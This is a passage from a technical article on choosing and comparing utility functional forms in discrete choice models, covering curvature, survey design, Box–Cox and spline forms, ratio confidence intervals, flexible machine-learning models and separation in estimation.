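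Comparisons with a third option can reveal a preference between two options that nobody has compared directly. *Time will tell* (2018) calls this family of models, which includes logit and probit, Fechnerian. In these models, if the analyst has seen only 3 against 1 and 5 against 1, the higher probability for 5 implies that people prefer 5 to 3. It doesn't determine how often they would choose 5 over 3, which is 0.690 under the logistic curve and 0.647 under the normal curve. *Time will tell* proves that response times can supply the missing information.

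These methods depend on noise in the choices. If the chooser never erred, they would always pick 3 over 1 and 5 over 3, and every utility function that rises up to level 5 would fit equally well. Noiseless choices therefore reveal only the order of the options. Adding prices makes that order more informative. The chooser would pay up to 6 euros to move from 1 to 3 and up to 2 euros to move from 3 to 5, so their choices would reveal each step's value in money, though still not the strength of any preference. Real choices are usually noisy. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people's choices between gambles are consistent about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

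### How a wrong error distribution can pass for curvature

Surveys about a change from the status quo often compare every option with the same baseline. For any assumed F, the analyst can then convert each option's probability into a utility that fits it exactly. A different F gives a different curve that fits equally well.

Suppose utility is linear, with a weight of 1 at every level, and respondents answer one question in ten at random. Level 3 then beats level 1 with probability 0.843, and level 5 beats level 1 with probability 0.934. A logit with a quadratic term reproduces both probabilities with u(x) = 1.19x − 0.089x², so the weight appears to fall from 1.02 at level 1 to 0.31 at level 5. The random answers keep every probability below 0.95, but the logit has no such ceiling, so their effect shows up in the fitted model as diminishing utility.

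Normal errors produce weaker false curvature, in the opposite direction. If utility is linear and level 3 is chosen over level 1 three times in four, a quadratic logit fitted to the same two pairs gives a weight that rises by about a quarter between levels 1 and 5. The error distribution may make little difference in most applications, but it can matter when a survey relies on comparing choice probabilities across pairs of different widths.

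Adding the pair 5 against 3 reveals both errors, because it has the same width as 3 against 1. In the survey with random answers, the false quadratic predicts a probability of 0.725 for the new pair, while the true probability is 0.843, the same as for 3 against 1. Comparing two pairs with equal widths and different midpoints tests for curvature without assuming anything about the shape of F.

They do assume that F is the same for both pairs. If people judge large amounts less carefully than small ones, they will choose 5 over 3 less consistently than 3 over 1 even when utility is linear. To avoid this problem, the analyst can raise the price of the higher level until the choices split evenly. In the example, this happens at 6 euros for the step from 1 to 3 and at 2 euros for the step from 3 to 5, however noisy the choices are at prices above or below these. Under linear utility, the two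 prices would be equal.

This reasoning underlies the maximum score method, which Charles Manski introduced in 1975. The method assumes only that people choose the option with the higher systematic utility more than half the time, and its estimates are the coefficients that predict the most choices correctly. The errors may have any distribution with a median of zero, and their spread may vary with the attributes. However, the method requires an attribute, such as price, that varies continuously over a wide range, and it does not use how far a probability lies above one half. Without a price, it would recover only the order of levels 1, 3 and 5.

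Manski's method still requires the analyst to specify the form of utility. *Nonparametric and Distribution-Free Estimation* (Matzkin 1992) showed that choices can identify both the utility function and the error distribution without a parametric form for either. Identification still requires some restriction, because otherwise a stretch in one could offset a stretch in the other. One possible restriction is homogeneity of degree one, which means that doubling every attribute doubles utility. This may suit a problem with several attributes, but with a single attribute it makes utility a straight line and so rules out curvature by assumption.

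Chen and Liu assume Gumbel errors but no specific formula for utility. They require only that utility be increasing and concave, so it never gets steeper. Requiring concavity makes the estimates more stable, but it would be no use to an analyst who wants to know whether weights fall at all.

Banzhaf notes that any utility function can explain any set of choices if the errors are unrestricted. Banzhaf's method therefore picks the function that makes the errors as small as possible. In the survey of environmental programmes from the Southern Appalachians, this function explained 97 per cent of the observations without any error. The average error was worth about $0.75, compared with about $75 in the mixed logit. How noisy the same answers appear can therefore depend on the analyst's assumptions.

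### Dividing the comparisons between slope and curvature

Survey designers usually choose comparisons that make the estimated coefficients as precise as possible under an assumed model. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, and an A-optimal design minimises the sum of the coefficients' variances. If the model is linear in one attribute and the designer expects choices to be close to even, every comparison in both designs uses the two levels that are furthest apart. With levels from 1 to 5, every question compares 5 with 1, so the answers can't be used to estimate curvature.

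In a quadratic logit, the variance of the estimated b₂ is approximately

1 / Σ p(1 − p)d²(m − m̄)²,

where the sum runs over all comparisons and m̄ is the average of m with weights p(1 − p)d². The formula rewards wide pairs, varied midpoints and choices that could go either way. Within a fixed range these aims conflict, because the widest pair has its midpoint in the centre. If choices were close to even, the best design for curvature alone would use pairs half the range apart, 3 against 1 and 5 against 3, in equal numbers.

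For the true utility in the example and 300 comparisons, the large-sample standard errors are as follows.

| Allocation of 300 comparisons | Standard error of the slope at level 3 | Standard error of b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| All on 5 against 1 | 0.074 | Not estimable |
| 270 on 5 against 1, 15 on each of the other two pairs | 0.075 | 0.121 |
| 100 on each of the three pairs | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| 150 on 3 against 1, 150 on 5 against 3 | 0.086 | 0.043 |

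The true curvature coefficient, b₂, is −0.2. Giving a token share of comparisons to pairs narrower than 5 versus 1 makes b₂ estimable, but the curvature would often go undetected because b₂ is less than two standard errors from zero. An equal split puts b₂ four standard errors from zero and makes the slope only about 10 per cent less precise. The slope loses little precision because people choose 5 over 1 so reliably that their answers carry little information. If choices were nearly even, moving all 300 comparisons away from the widest pair would double the standard error of the slope.

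Interactions require larger samples because there are so many of them. Six attributes need 6 coefficients in a linear model, another 6 for squares and 15 for the products of pairs. Going from 6 coefficients to 27 multiplies Li and Xu's sufficient sample by roughly 10 for existence and 20 for accuracy, if nothing else changes. Many designers therefore plan for main effects only, allowing each attribute its own effects but no interactions. Torres and colleagues did so in their simulations, citing a textbook estimate that such designs typically explain 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in choice. This is a reasonable simplification for prediction, but it may make interactions impossible to detect, and their effects may be added to the main weights, as in the case of the two yes-or-no attributes.

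Torres and colleagues also report that Scarpa and Rose (2008) compared several design strategies and concluded that an analyst with the budget for a large sample need not worry about the design. This is sound advice about precision if the assumed utility function has the right form. More answers will shrink every standard error in the table, but they will not fill in the missing entry in the first row. A designer who cannot include all 27 coefficients can still pick the few squares and products that seem plausible, include them when calculating the design, and check the rank of the matrix before collecting any answers.

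## Candidate forms and how to read a weight from each

Even when the comparisons can reveal curvature, the analyst has to choose which curves to fit. The table lists the usual candidates, where x and y are attributes, p is a price, and the weight is the slope of utility with respect to x or p.

| Form | Utility | Weight | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | bx | b | 1 |
| Quadratic | b₁x + b₂x² | b₁ + 2b₂x | 2 |
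| Logarithm | b ln x | b/x | 1 |
| Linear plus logarithm | b₁x + b₂ ln x | b₁ + b₂/x | 2 |
| Power | bx^λ | bλx^(λ−1) | 2 |
| Box–Cox | b(x^λ − 1)/λ | bx^(λ−1) | 2 |
| Piecewise linear | A straight line in each segment | That segment's slope | One per segment |
| Cubic spline | A cubic in each segment, with smooth joins | Slope of the local cubic | k + 3 for k joins |
| Free level effects | A separate utility for each of L levels | None, only differences between levels | L − 1 |
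| Interaction | b₁x + b₂y + b₃xy | b₁ + b₃y | 3 for the two attributes |
| Cobb–Douglas, in logarithms | b₁ ln x + b₂ ln y | b₁/x | 2 for the two attributes |
| Jump at zero price | bp, plus z if p = 0 | b at positive prices | 2 |

All of these except the power and Box–Cox forms are linear in their coefficients, so an analyst can fit them as logistic regressions on differences in the transformed attributes.

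### Straight lines and quadratics

A linear form needs only one coefficient per attribute, so it is a sensible baseline when the levels are close together or the sample is small. Its predictions outside the range of levels shown in the choices depend entirely on the assumption that the weight stays the same.

A quadratic needs one more coefficient and can represent a weight that falls, rises or changes sign. According to *Coding of Attribute Levels*, a handbook chapter on choice experiments, one of the first environmental studies to use squared terms (Adamowicz and colleagues, 1998) found that they fitted better than straight lines. A quadratic can also describe an ideal level. The running example, 2x − 0.2x², equals 5 − 0.2(x − 5)², so utility falls with the squared distance from an ideal of 5. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (Cao, Nock and Davis,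 2026) uses squared distance from an ideal as one of its simulated choice rules.

Every quadratic has a turning point, at x = −b₁/(2b₂), even if the preferences behind the choices have none. Suppose a chooser's true utility is 2 ln x, so they always want more x, and the survey offers levels 1, 3 and 5. A quadratic fits these choices perfectly and peaks at 5.7. It predicts that the chooser would take 8 over 5 with probability 0.34, but the true probability is 0.72. A turning point just above the highest level offered is therefore weak evidence that people ever stop wanting more.

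### Logarithms, powers and Box–Cox

Bierlaire's *Introduction to choice models* motivates the logarithm by comparing the effect of adding five minutes to a five-minute trip with that of adding them to a two-hour trip. Under a logarithm, equal percentage changes have equal effects. Going from 5 to 10 minutes changes the logarithm by 0.693, and going from 120 to 125 changes it by 0.041, about a seventeenth as much. The logarithm needs no more coefficients than a straight line. Its coefficient is the same whether the analyst records time in minutes or hours, because a change of units only adds a constant to ln x.

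The logarithm never peaks, and it is undefined at x = 0. Analysts often handle zeros by using ln(x + c), where c is a small constant, and a teaching note from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, gives the same kind of shift for the Box–Cox form. If some options have none of the attribute, the analyst's choice of c largely determines how much having any of it is worth. With c = 1, the first unit of x adds 41 per cent as much utility as the next nine units together, while with c = 0.01 it adds twice as much as those nine.

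Transport researchers discuss the choice between linear and logarithmic forms in terms of "cost damping", the tendency of travellers to become less sensitive to an extra euro or minute as trips get longer. Rich and Mabit (2016), in *Cost damping and functional form in transport models*, compare the forms by their elasticities, the percentage change in a choice probability when cost rises by one per cent. Write P for the probability of choosing the option, x for its cost, and b for the coefficient on cost or its logarithm. The elasticity is bx(1 − P) under a linear form, which grows in proportion to cost for a given P, and b(1 − P) under a logarithmic form, which depends on cost only through P. A form with both terms lies between the two if both coefficients are negative.

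The cost weight can fall even if people mind an extra euro just as much. Rich and Mabit point out that cars carry more passengers on long trips, so each person may pay a smaller share of the cost that the analyst recorded. The random error may also grow with distance, which lowers every coefficient. People who make expensive trips may be those with the most to gain at the destination. A curve fitted to data with all of these effects can still predict demand well, but its slope mixes them with taste.

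*Coding of Attribute Levels* advises against making cost non-linear, to keep welfare estimates valid. If the cost weight is constant, dividing by it converts any utility difference into money. If the weight falls as cost rises, the money value of an improvement depends on how much the person already pays. This is good advice for a survey meant to value a policy using a few similar prices. It is less persuasive for a national travel model with fares from two to two hundred euros, because a constant weight would be wrong for most trips.

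The Box–Cox form, introduced in 1964, has a shape parameter, λ, that is estimated from the data. The form is a straight line at λ = 1 and approaches the logarithm as λ approaches 0. An example in the documentation of Biogeme, a program for estimating choice models, applies this form to travel time and keeps cost linear (Biogeme's *Box-Cox transforms*). The value of time is then b × time^(λ−1) divided by the cost coefficient, where b is the time coefficient. When λ is below 1, this value is lower for longer trips.

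The coefficient b is the weight at x = 1, whatever λ is, so it depends on the unit of x. *Dimensional Analysis in Statistical Modelling* (2020) makes the more general point that a power transformation changes the units of measurement. Switching from hours to minutes divides a linear coefficient by 60, divides a Box–Cox coefficient with λ = 0.5 by 7.7, and leaves a logarithmic one unchanged. Estimation is also harder, since the log-likelihood may have more than one peak. Benitez and Vazquez found several peaks of similar height in a nested logit model, which lets similar options share part of their random error.

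### Bends, steps and free levels

A piecewise linear form lets the weight change at chosen breakpoints. Bierlaire's *Choice with multiple alternatives* splits travel time at 90, 180 and 270 minutes and estimates one coefficient for each of the four segments. This form suits attributes with known thresholds. However, the analyst usually has to pick the breakpoints, and the last segment stays linear indefinitely.

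The coefficients also depend on how the analyst codes the segments, even when the line is the same. With one bend at x = 3, the line through the true utilities at levels 1, 3 and 5 has a slope of 1.2 before the bend and 0.4 after it. The coefficients can be those two slopes, or the first slope and the change at the bend (1.2 and −0.8). In Li and Xu's coding, each coefficient is the utility gained over a whole segment. In the example these are 2.4 and 0.8, or 0.75 and 0.25 after Li and Xu's normalisation, which makes total utility over the range equal to 1.

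A cubic spline replaces the straight segments with cubic curves that join smoothly, so the weight changes gradually. The spline can bend in implausible ways where data are sparse, especially near the ends of the range. A step function gives every level within an interval the same utility, so the weight is zero inside each interval and utility changes only at the boundaries.

Free level effects make no assumption about shape. The earlier effects of 2.4 for level 3 and 3.2 for level 5 use dummy coding, which measures each level from an omitted one. Effects coding measures each level from the average of all the levels and gives −1.87, 0.53 and 1.33. Both codings give the same differences between levels and the same predictions, which is why *Coding of Attribute Levels* recommends the simpler dummy coding for standard models. Free effects require a coefficient for every level after the first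 and don't estimate the utility of levels in between. Sampling noise can make a higher level look worse than a lower one. When the levels are unevenly spaced, the analyst has to divide each difference by the distance between levels before comparing slopes.

### When one attribute changes the weight of another

An interaction makes the weight of x depend on the level of y. In a model with the terms 0.5x and 0.1xy, where y runs from 10 to 20, the coefficient on x is 0.5, but the weight of x runs from 1.5 to 2.5. The coefficient is the weight of x at y = 0, and no option in the data had that value. If the analyst replaces y with y − 15, the coefficient on x becomes 2.0, the weight at y = 15, and the predictions don't change.

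The Cobb–Douglas form from economics multiplies the attributes together, as x^a × y^b, so having more of one raises the weight of the other. Its logarithm is a ln x + b ln y. Both versions rank options in the same order and have the same marginal rate of substitution, (a/b) × (y/x), but they give different choice probabilities in a logit, which depends on the size of utility differences. With a = b = 0.5, the probability of choosing (4, 4) over (1, 1) is 0.95 under the product form and 0.80 under the logarithmic form. For (8, 8) against (2, 2), the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.80.

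Rich and Mabit show that, for travel, the logarithmic version makes the value of time equal to the ratio of the time and cost coefficients multiplied by cost/time. If the two coefficients are equal, a minute is worth the trip's average fare per minute, which is 0.20 euros on a 50-minute trip that costs 10 euros and 0.50 euros on a two-hour trip that costs 60. This may be plausible when comparing long and short trips, but it also implies that raising the fare on a given train makes its passengers value time more.

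### A jump at zero price

Some buyers may treat a free option differently from one that costs a few cents. An analyst can allow for this by adding an indicator that equals 1 when the price is zero. Suppose the price weight is −0.4 per euro and the indicator's weight is 0.6. Cutting the price from 2 euros to 1 then adds 0.4 to utility, and cutting it from 1 to zero adds 1.0. A straight line fitted to equal numbers of comparisons between these three prices has a slope of about −0.7. With that slope, an attribute with weight 1 appears to be worth about 1.40 euros, but buyers choosing between positive prices would pay 2.50 for it.

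Separating the jump from the slope requires data with at least two positive prices as well as zero. In many surveys, only the status quo is free, so the constant for the status quo absorbs the jump along with any general reluctance to change.

### Why raw coefficients are not comparable

The linear coefficient of a quadratic is the slope at the level the analyst sets as zero. Substituting x = z + 3 into the running example gives 4.2 + 0.8z − 0.2z². The linear coefficient falls from 2.0 to 0.8, although every utility difference and predicted probability is unchanged. The standard errors below are for 100 comparisons on each of the three pairs.

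| How the analyst measures x | Linear coefficient | Its standard error | Squared coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 | 2.00 | 0.34 | −0.20 |
| From 3 | 0.80 | 0.08 | −0.20 |
| From 5 | 0.00 | 0.19 | −0.20 |
| From 3, in standard deviations | 1.31 | 0.13 | −0.53 |

The linear term is highly significant in the first two rows and zero in the third, so its significance doesn't show whether x matters. Subtracting a reference level (centring) is still useful because the coefficient is then the weight at a level of interest.

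Standardising, which also divides by the standard deviation, makes the coefficient depend on the spread of the data. In a survey with levels 2, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 3 and 5, the same preferences would give a standardised linear coefficient of 0.65, half the 1.31 in the table. Standardised coefficients can help compare attributes within one dataset, but they make comparisons between datasets worse.

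Using different forms adds to the confusion. The next table shows the estimates each form would give with unlimited data split equally among the three pairs, assuming the two options in each pair are the same on every other attribute.

| Form | Coefficients | Weight at 1 | Weight at 3 | Weight at 5 | Utility of 1 → 3 | Utility of 3 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
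| Logarithm | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 2.17 | 1.01 |
| Quadratic (true) | 2.00 and −0.20 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| Box–Cox | 2.71, with λ = −0.41 | 2.71 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| Piecewise linear, bend at 3 | 1.20 and 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.20 below, 0.40 above | 0.40 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| Free level effects | 2.40 and 3.20 | None | None | None | 2.40 | 0.80 |

The logarithm's coefficient, 1.98, is the weight at level 1, while the quadratic's, 2.00, is the weight at level 0, so their similarity is a coincidence. The linear coefficient, 0.74, is far smaller than both, but at level 3 the weight is 0.74 under the linear form, 0.66 under the logarithmic and 0.80 under the quadratic.

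The last four forms predict the same probability for every pair, as expected with only three levels, but their weights at level 1 range from 1.20 to 2.71. They give the same utility difference between any two levels that the survey offered, because the choices measured those differences. The weight at level 1 is a slope at a single point, so it depends on how each form interpolates between the levels.

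### Quantities that can be compared

To compare forms, the analyst should convert the coefficients into quantities that mean the same thing under each form. If the running example has a second attribute, y, with a constant weight of 1, the utility function becomes u = 2x − 0.2x² + y.

| Quantity | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal utility at a stated level x₀ | Slope of u at x₀ | 0.8 at x = 3 |
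| Average marginal utility in a stated population | Mean of the slopes at each member's x | 0.8 with equal shares at 1, 3 and 5 |
| Utility of a stated change | u(x₁) − u(x₀) | 2.4 from 1 to 3 |
| Marginal rate of substitution | Slope for x divided by slope for y | 0.8 units of y per unit of x at x = 3 |
| Importance over a range | Rₓ / (Rₓ + Rᵧ), where R is the highest minus the lowest utility from that attribute | 62% if x runs from 1 to 5 and y from 0 to 2 |

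Each value needs to be reported with the distribution of levels it assumes. If 70 per cent of the population is at level 1 and the rest at level 3, the average marginal utility is 1.36 instead of 0.8. With a quadratic utility function, the average marginal utility equals the marginal utility at the average level, but with other functions it generally doesn't. For the fitted logarithmic function with equal shares at the three levels, the average marginal utility is 1.01, while the marginal utility at the average level is 0.66.

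The marginal rate of substitution holds only for small changes. Moving x from 1 to 3 is worth 2.4 units of y, which is the utility of the change divided by the weight of y. Multiplying the rate of 1.6 at x = 1 by the change of 2 would give 3.2, which is too high because the weight of x falls between 1 and 3. The rate can also depend heavily on the assumed form. In *Specification of the Utility Function in Discrete Choice Experiments*, a study of waiting times for hip and knee replacements, van der Pol, Currie and colleagues obtained much higher rates of substitution from a linear utility than from non-linear ones.

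Importance depends on the ranges as much as on preferences. If y runs from 0 to 8 instead of 0 to 2, the importance of x drops from 62 to 29 per cent. The calculation must also use the highest and lowest utilities, which may not be at the ends of the range. For example, x = 3 and x = 7 have equal utility, but utility varies by 0.8 between them.

If a model is misspecified, even the order of its coefficients can differ from the attributes' true order of importance. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study how people combine scores on several criteria into an overall score. They prove that if the true relation is not linear and some combinations of scores are much more common than others, a linear model can give the larger coefficient to the less important criterion.

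Only the last two quantities in the table are independent of scale, so only they are suitable for comparing groups that may differ in how noisily they choose.

### How precise a ratio is

A ratio of two estimates is uncertain in both its parts. For r = a/c, the delta method replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation around the estimates, which gives

Var(r) ≈ [Var(a) + r² Var(c) − 2r Cov(a, c)] / c².

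For the marginal rate of substitution, a is the slope for x at the stated level and c is the coefficient on y. Suppose the analyst estimates the coefficient on y as 1 with a standard error of 0.1, independently of the other estimates. With 100 comparisons on each pair, the rate is 1.6 at level 1 (standard error 0.29), 0.8 at level 3 (0.11), and zero at level 5 (0.19). The estimate is most precise near the middle of the data, so a single standard error for "the weight of x" would not show how precision varies with the level of x.

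A popular alternative, the Krinsky–Robb method, draws many pairs of coefficients from the normal distribution implied by the estimates, calculates the ratio for each draw and reports percentiles. The resulting interval need not be symmetric. But if the denominator can come close to zero, the standard deviation of the draws is meaningless. Carson and Czajkowski simulated a case in which both coefficients are 1 and the denominator is barely significant at the 5 per cent level. The standard deviation of the ratio was 0.82 after 100 draws, 24 after 1,000 and 12,770 after 100 million. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles converged to −0.52 and 4.29, while the delta method gave an unremarkable interval from 0 to 2.

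Fieller's method avoids dividing. It keeps every value of r for which a − rc is not significantly different from zero, so a 95 per cent interval contains all r with

(a − rc)² ≤ 1.96² × [Var(a) + r² Var(c) − 2r Cov(a, c)].

In Carson and Czajkowski's example this includes every number from zero upwards. The interval is infinite because the data cannot put an upper limit on the ratio. A rule of thumb, which they trace to Finney's 1971 textbook, is to trust the delta method only when the denominator is at least 8.75 standard errors from zero. Applied work often falls short of this. With a standard error of 0.1 on y, the running example meets this threshold, and the two methods give similar intervals for the rate at level 3, 0.58 to 1.02 for the delta method and 0.60 to 1.06 for Fieller's. With a standard error of 0.4, the delta method would give 0.15 to 1.45 and Fieller's method 0.43 to 3.72.

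A quadratic's turning point is also a ratio, with the curvature coefficient in the denominator. In the example, that coefficient is four standard errors from zero. The delta-method interval for the peak runs from 4.1 to 5.9, and the Fieller interval runs from 4.4 to 6.7.

Analysts can estimate the ratio of coefficients directly by writing utility as c(y + vx), where y is money and v is the willingness to pay for x. Choice modellers call this working in willingness-to-pay space. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) shows that if the coefficients don't vary randomly between people, this is the usual model with its parameters written differently, although many applied papers present it as a rival. Both versions give the same maximum likelihood and the same willingness to pay, and the standard error of v matches the one the delta method gives for the usual model.

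Hess's description of the delta standard error as exact is compatible with Carson and Czajkowski's infinite standard error, because the two refer to different things. Hess means the standard error that maximum likelihood theory assigns to the ratio in large samples, while Carson and Czajkowski ask how widely the ratio would vary in a sample of the size at hand. The difference has no practical effect in a large sample with a precisely estimated cost coefficient. When the cost coefficient is imprecise, large-sample theory is a poor guide, and reparameterising the model does not add information about cost. A likelihood-ratio interval, which contains the values of v that reduce the maximum log-likelihood by less than 1.92, is a better choice because it can be asymmetric and does not depend on how the model is parameterised.

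The direct method is harder to estimate because its utility contains the product of c and v, so the log-likelihood is no longer concave. If a search starts with the wrong sign for c, c can drift towards zero while v grows without limit. Helveston therefore runs the search from several random starting points.

A directly estimated v is also not always a willingness to pay. Hess shows that it equals the ratio of slopes only if x and money both enter linearly and without interactions. If x enters as a quadratic, it can be centred. With x measured from 3, the coefficient on the linear term inside the brackets is the willingness to pay at level 3. If income changes only the weight of cost, richer people have a higher willingness to pay for everything, and v is the willingness to pay of someone with an average income. If the analyst mistakenly lets income multiply the whole of c(y + vx), income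 cancels from every ratio, so rich and poor have the same willingness to pay in the model.

Denominators near zero cause more trouble when the weights vary between people. If the weights of price and another attribute are both normally distributed across the population, some people have price weights close to zero, and willingness to pay has infinite variance. In an example with yoghurt brands, Helveston found that changing the price weight from fixed to normally distributed raised the variance by two orders of magnitude. Estimating in willingness-to-pay space helps because the analyst then chooses the distribution of willingness to pay directly.

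### Curves learned from the data

Analysts who don't trust any formula can let an algorithm find the curve. Kitch and Shah require only that the overall score never falls when an attribute improves. Their method, a form of isotonic regression, penalizes departures from a linear function and sets the strength of the penalty by testing predictions on held-out data. It learns from overall scores rather than pairwise choices, but the problem of functional form is the same. On simulated data, it performed about as well as linear regression when preferences were linear, and much better when they followed a Cobb–Douglas form or depended only on the scarcest attribute.

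On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, the method had up to 69 per cent less reducible error (the error that a better function could remove) than linear regression. It predicted individual ratings only modestly better, because most of the variation in ratings was noise. An analyst who looked only at predictive accuracy would have concluded that the form of the utility function hardly mattered.

The fitted function has no coefficients, so a weight is the change in the predicted score when one criterion rises by a point. That change can depend on the criterion's starting level and on the levels of the other criteria. With three criteria on scales from 1 to 4, there are 48 such changes for each criterion, so the analyst has to average them over a stated population or pick a few to report.

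*RUMBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2024) keeps the random utility model but replaces each linear term with a sum of small decision trees. Each tree splits the range of an attribute and adds a constant to utility on either side of the split, and the algorithm keeps adding trees that improve the fit. The analyst can require utility to fall as cost rises and choose which attributes may interact. Each option's utility depends only on its own attributes and the chooser's characteristics, whereas in many machine-learning models a change in the bus fare could alter the utility of the train.

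A sum of such trees is a step function, whose slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is infinite. The ratio of slopes that defines the value of time therefore doesn't exist. Salvadé and Hillel fit smooth cubic splines through the steps and calculate the value of time from those. A weight from this model thus depends on the smoothing as well as the choices, though the smoothing has much less effect on the utility of a change between two distant levels.

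Other researchers combine a logit with a neural network, and which part of the model is readable depends on what the network replaces. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) describes the main designs. L-MNL adds a network to a conventional utility function, with different variables in each part. TasteNet-MNL uses a network to predict a person's coefficients from their characteristics. ResLogit adds a network of residual terms to the logit utilities.

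The linear coefficients in L-MNL can be read as weights only if the network does not use the same variables. If the utility is bx + g(x, y) and g is a flexible network, any part of bx can move into g without changing a single prediction. The choices then determine only the full weight of x, which is b plus the slope of g in x, and not b itself. TasteNet-MNL keeps its coefficients readable, but in its basic form each person's utility is still linear in the attributes. The weight of a minute of travel can differ between rich and poor commuters, but for any one commuter the sixtieth minute has the same weight as the first. *Functional effects models* (2025) distinguishes models with a separate learned function for each attribute, which can be plotted as a curve, from those in which all variables can interact. With unrestricted interactions, the weight of an attribute may depend on everything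 else about the option and the person.

Flexible models usually predict new choices better than a standard logit, as Cao and colleagues found when they simulated choices between pairs of options under five decision rules. But better prediction doesn't guarantee sensible responses to changes in the attributes. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, described in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026), a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted travel choices better than logit models but gave unreasonable responses to such changes. Salvadé and Hillel point out that unrestricted models can even produce a negative value of time, which would mean that travellers pay to arrive later.

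Restricting the direction of each effect removes the worst of these errors with little loss of accuracy. *Deep neural networks for choice analysis* (2024) adds a penalty during training whenever the predicted demand for an option rises with its cost. With this penalty, both a standard network and TasteNet responded to cost in the right direction on travel surveys from Chicago and London, and their predictions were no less accurate. A correct sign does not guarantee a correct weight, though. The Box–Cox curve fitted to the running example slopes the right way between levels 1 and 5 and predicts every pair perfectly, but its weight at level 1 is 70 per cent too high.

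## Estimating the forms and testing them

Since different forms can give different weights from the same choices, an analyst should fit several of them, find out which ones the choices rule out, and report how much the weights vary among the rest. A sensible order of work is:

1. Count how often each option won in each type of comparison, then fit free level effects and plot them.
2. Pick candidate forms that could plausibly follow the plotted points, and fit each one by maximum likelihood.
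3. Check that the estimates are finite and that the standard errors allow for repeated answers from the same person.
4. Compare the forms using formal tests, held-out choices and their errors at each level.
5. Convert every form to the same quantities, such as the weight at a stated level, and report the spread.

### Starting with free level effects

Suppose an analyst has 100 choices for each pair in the running example, and the observed shares equal the true probabilities. The free level effects are 2.40 for level 3 and 3.20 for level 5, with standard errors of 0.30 and 0.33. The plotted points rise steeply and then flatten. Error bars on such a plot can mislead because level 1 has none (the analyst fixed its utility at zero) and the errors at the other two levels are correlated. Comparing the steps is safer. Going from level 1 to level 3 adds 2.40 and going from level 3 to level 5 adds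 0.80, a difference of 1.60 with a standard error of 0.40. A straight line therefore looks doubtful even before the analyst fits one.

An attribute with many values, such as travel time, needs its values grouped into intervals first. Five or six intervals with similar numbers of choices in each are usually enough to show the general shape.

Fitting most of the candidate forms is routine. For the Box–Cox form, the analyst can estimate b at each value of λ on a grid and keep the λ with the highest likelihood. This takes longer than a direct search, but it shows whether the likelihood has several peaks.

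### When a coefficient has no finite estimate

With 20 choices per pair, there is an 8 per cent chance that people always choose 3 over 1 and always choose 5 over 1. With 10 choices per pair, the chance is 29 per cent. When this happens, the maximum likelihood estimate doesn't exist, a problem known as separation. In the quadratic form, b₁ goes to plus infinity and b₂ to minus infinity, while the estimated peak moves to 4, a level that nobody saw.

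Flexible forms are more likely than the linear form to have no finite estimate. With 20 choices per pair, the linear form has no finite estimate only if all 60 choices are for the higher level, which has a probability of about 1 in 20,000.

Software often stops at some large number and reports it as the estimate. The usual symptom is a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error. Their ratio is then close to zero, so the strongest effect in the data can look insignificant. Li and Xu checked for separation directly in their simulations, using Konis's linear programming method.

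According to *Bias Reduction as a Remedy to the Consequences of Infinite Estimates* (2021), most methods in econometrics deal with separation by dropping the variable responsible, which can cause other problems. Here, dropping x² would make the estimates finite, but it would also impose the constant weight that the analyst set out to test.

Firth's correction keeps the variable and adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. This term falls without limit as any coefficient goes to infinity. For a single pair, the correction is equivalent to adding half a choice to each side, so 20 wins out of 20 give a utility difference of ln(20.5/0.5), or about 3.7. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) proves that the corrected estimates are always finite. *Empirical bias-reducing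 adjustments to estimating functions* (2020) notes that the proof also covers probit and several other curves. *Using Firth's method for model estimation and market segmentation* (Kessels, Jones and Goos, 2019) adapts the correction to choice experiments with small samples. *Bias reduction using Firth's penalized likelihood technique*, in the documentation for the R package mclogit, shows how to turn it on.

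Li and Xu compared the correction with ordinary maximum likelihood in 3,000 simulated surveys at each sample size. With 50 coefficients and up to 150 choices, ordinary estimates did not exist in most trials. Ordinary estimates needed about 1,650 choices to approach the best accuracy that theory allows, while corrected estimates approached it once the sample passed about 450. Li and Xu therefore recommend the correction as the more reliable default for small surveys with fixed questions. Its main disadvantage is that it generally makes the function to be maximised non-concave.

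A finite estimate can still contain very little information. Suppose people choose 3 over 1 in all 20 choices, 5 over 1 in all 20, and 5 over 3 in 14 of 20. With Firth's correction, the estimated step from 1 to 3 is 4.05, although its true value is 2.40. Li and Xu point out that when the data are separated, the size of such an estimate comes mainly from the correction. The analyst can report that the step is large and give a lower limit, but should not use 4.05 to calculate willingness to pay.

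### Penalties on x and x²

Ridge regression also keeps estimates finite, by subtracting a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients from the log-likelihood. Using the same multiple for every coefficient only makes sense if the variables are on a common scale, so *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (2020) calls for standardising them first.

When a quadratic is fitted with a penalty, the estimates depend on where x is measured from as well as on its scale. Suppose the analyst subtracts 2.5 × (b₁² + b₂²) from the log-likelihood with 100 choices per pair. If x is measured from zero, the estimates of b₁ and b₂ are 1.33 and −0.10, which halves the true curvature and moves the peak from 5 to 6.5. If x is measured from 3, the same choices and penalty give a curvature of −0.19 and leave the peak at 5.0. The difference arises because x and x² rise together when x is measured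 from zero, so a much smaller b₁ with somewhat less curvature fits almost as well. Centring x before squaring it removes most of this correlation. The analyst should therefore do that first, then standardise both terms and check that the weights don't change much when the penalty is weaker.

### Several choices from one person

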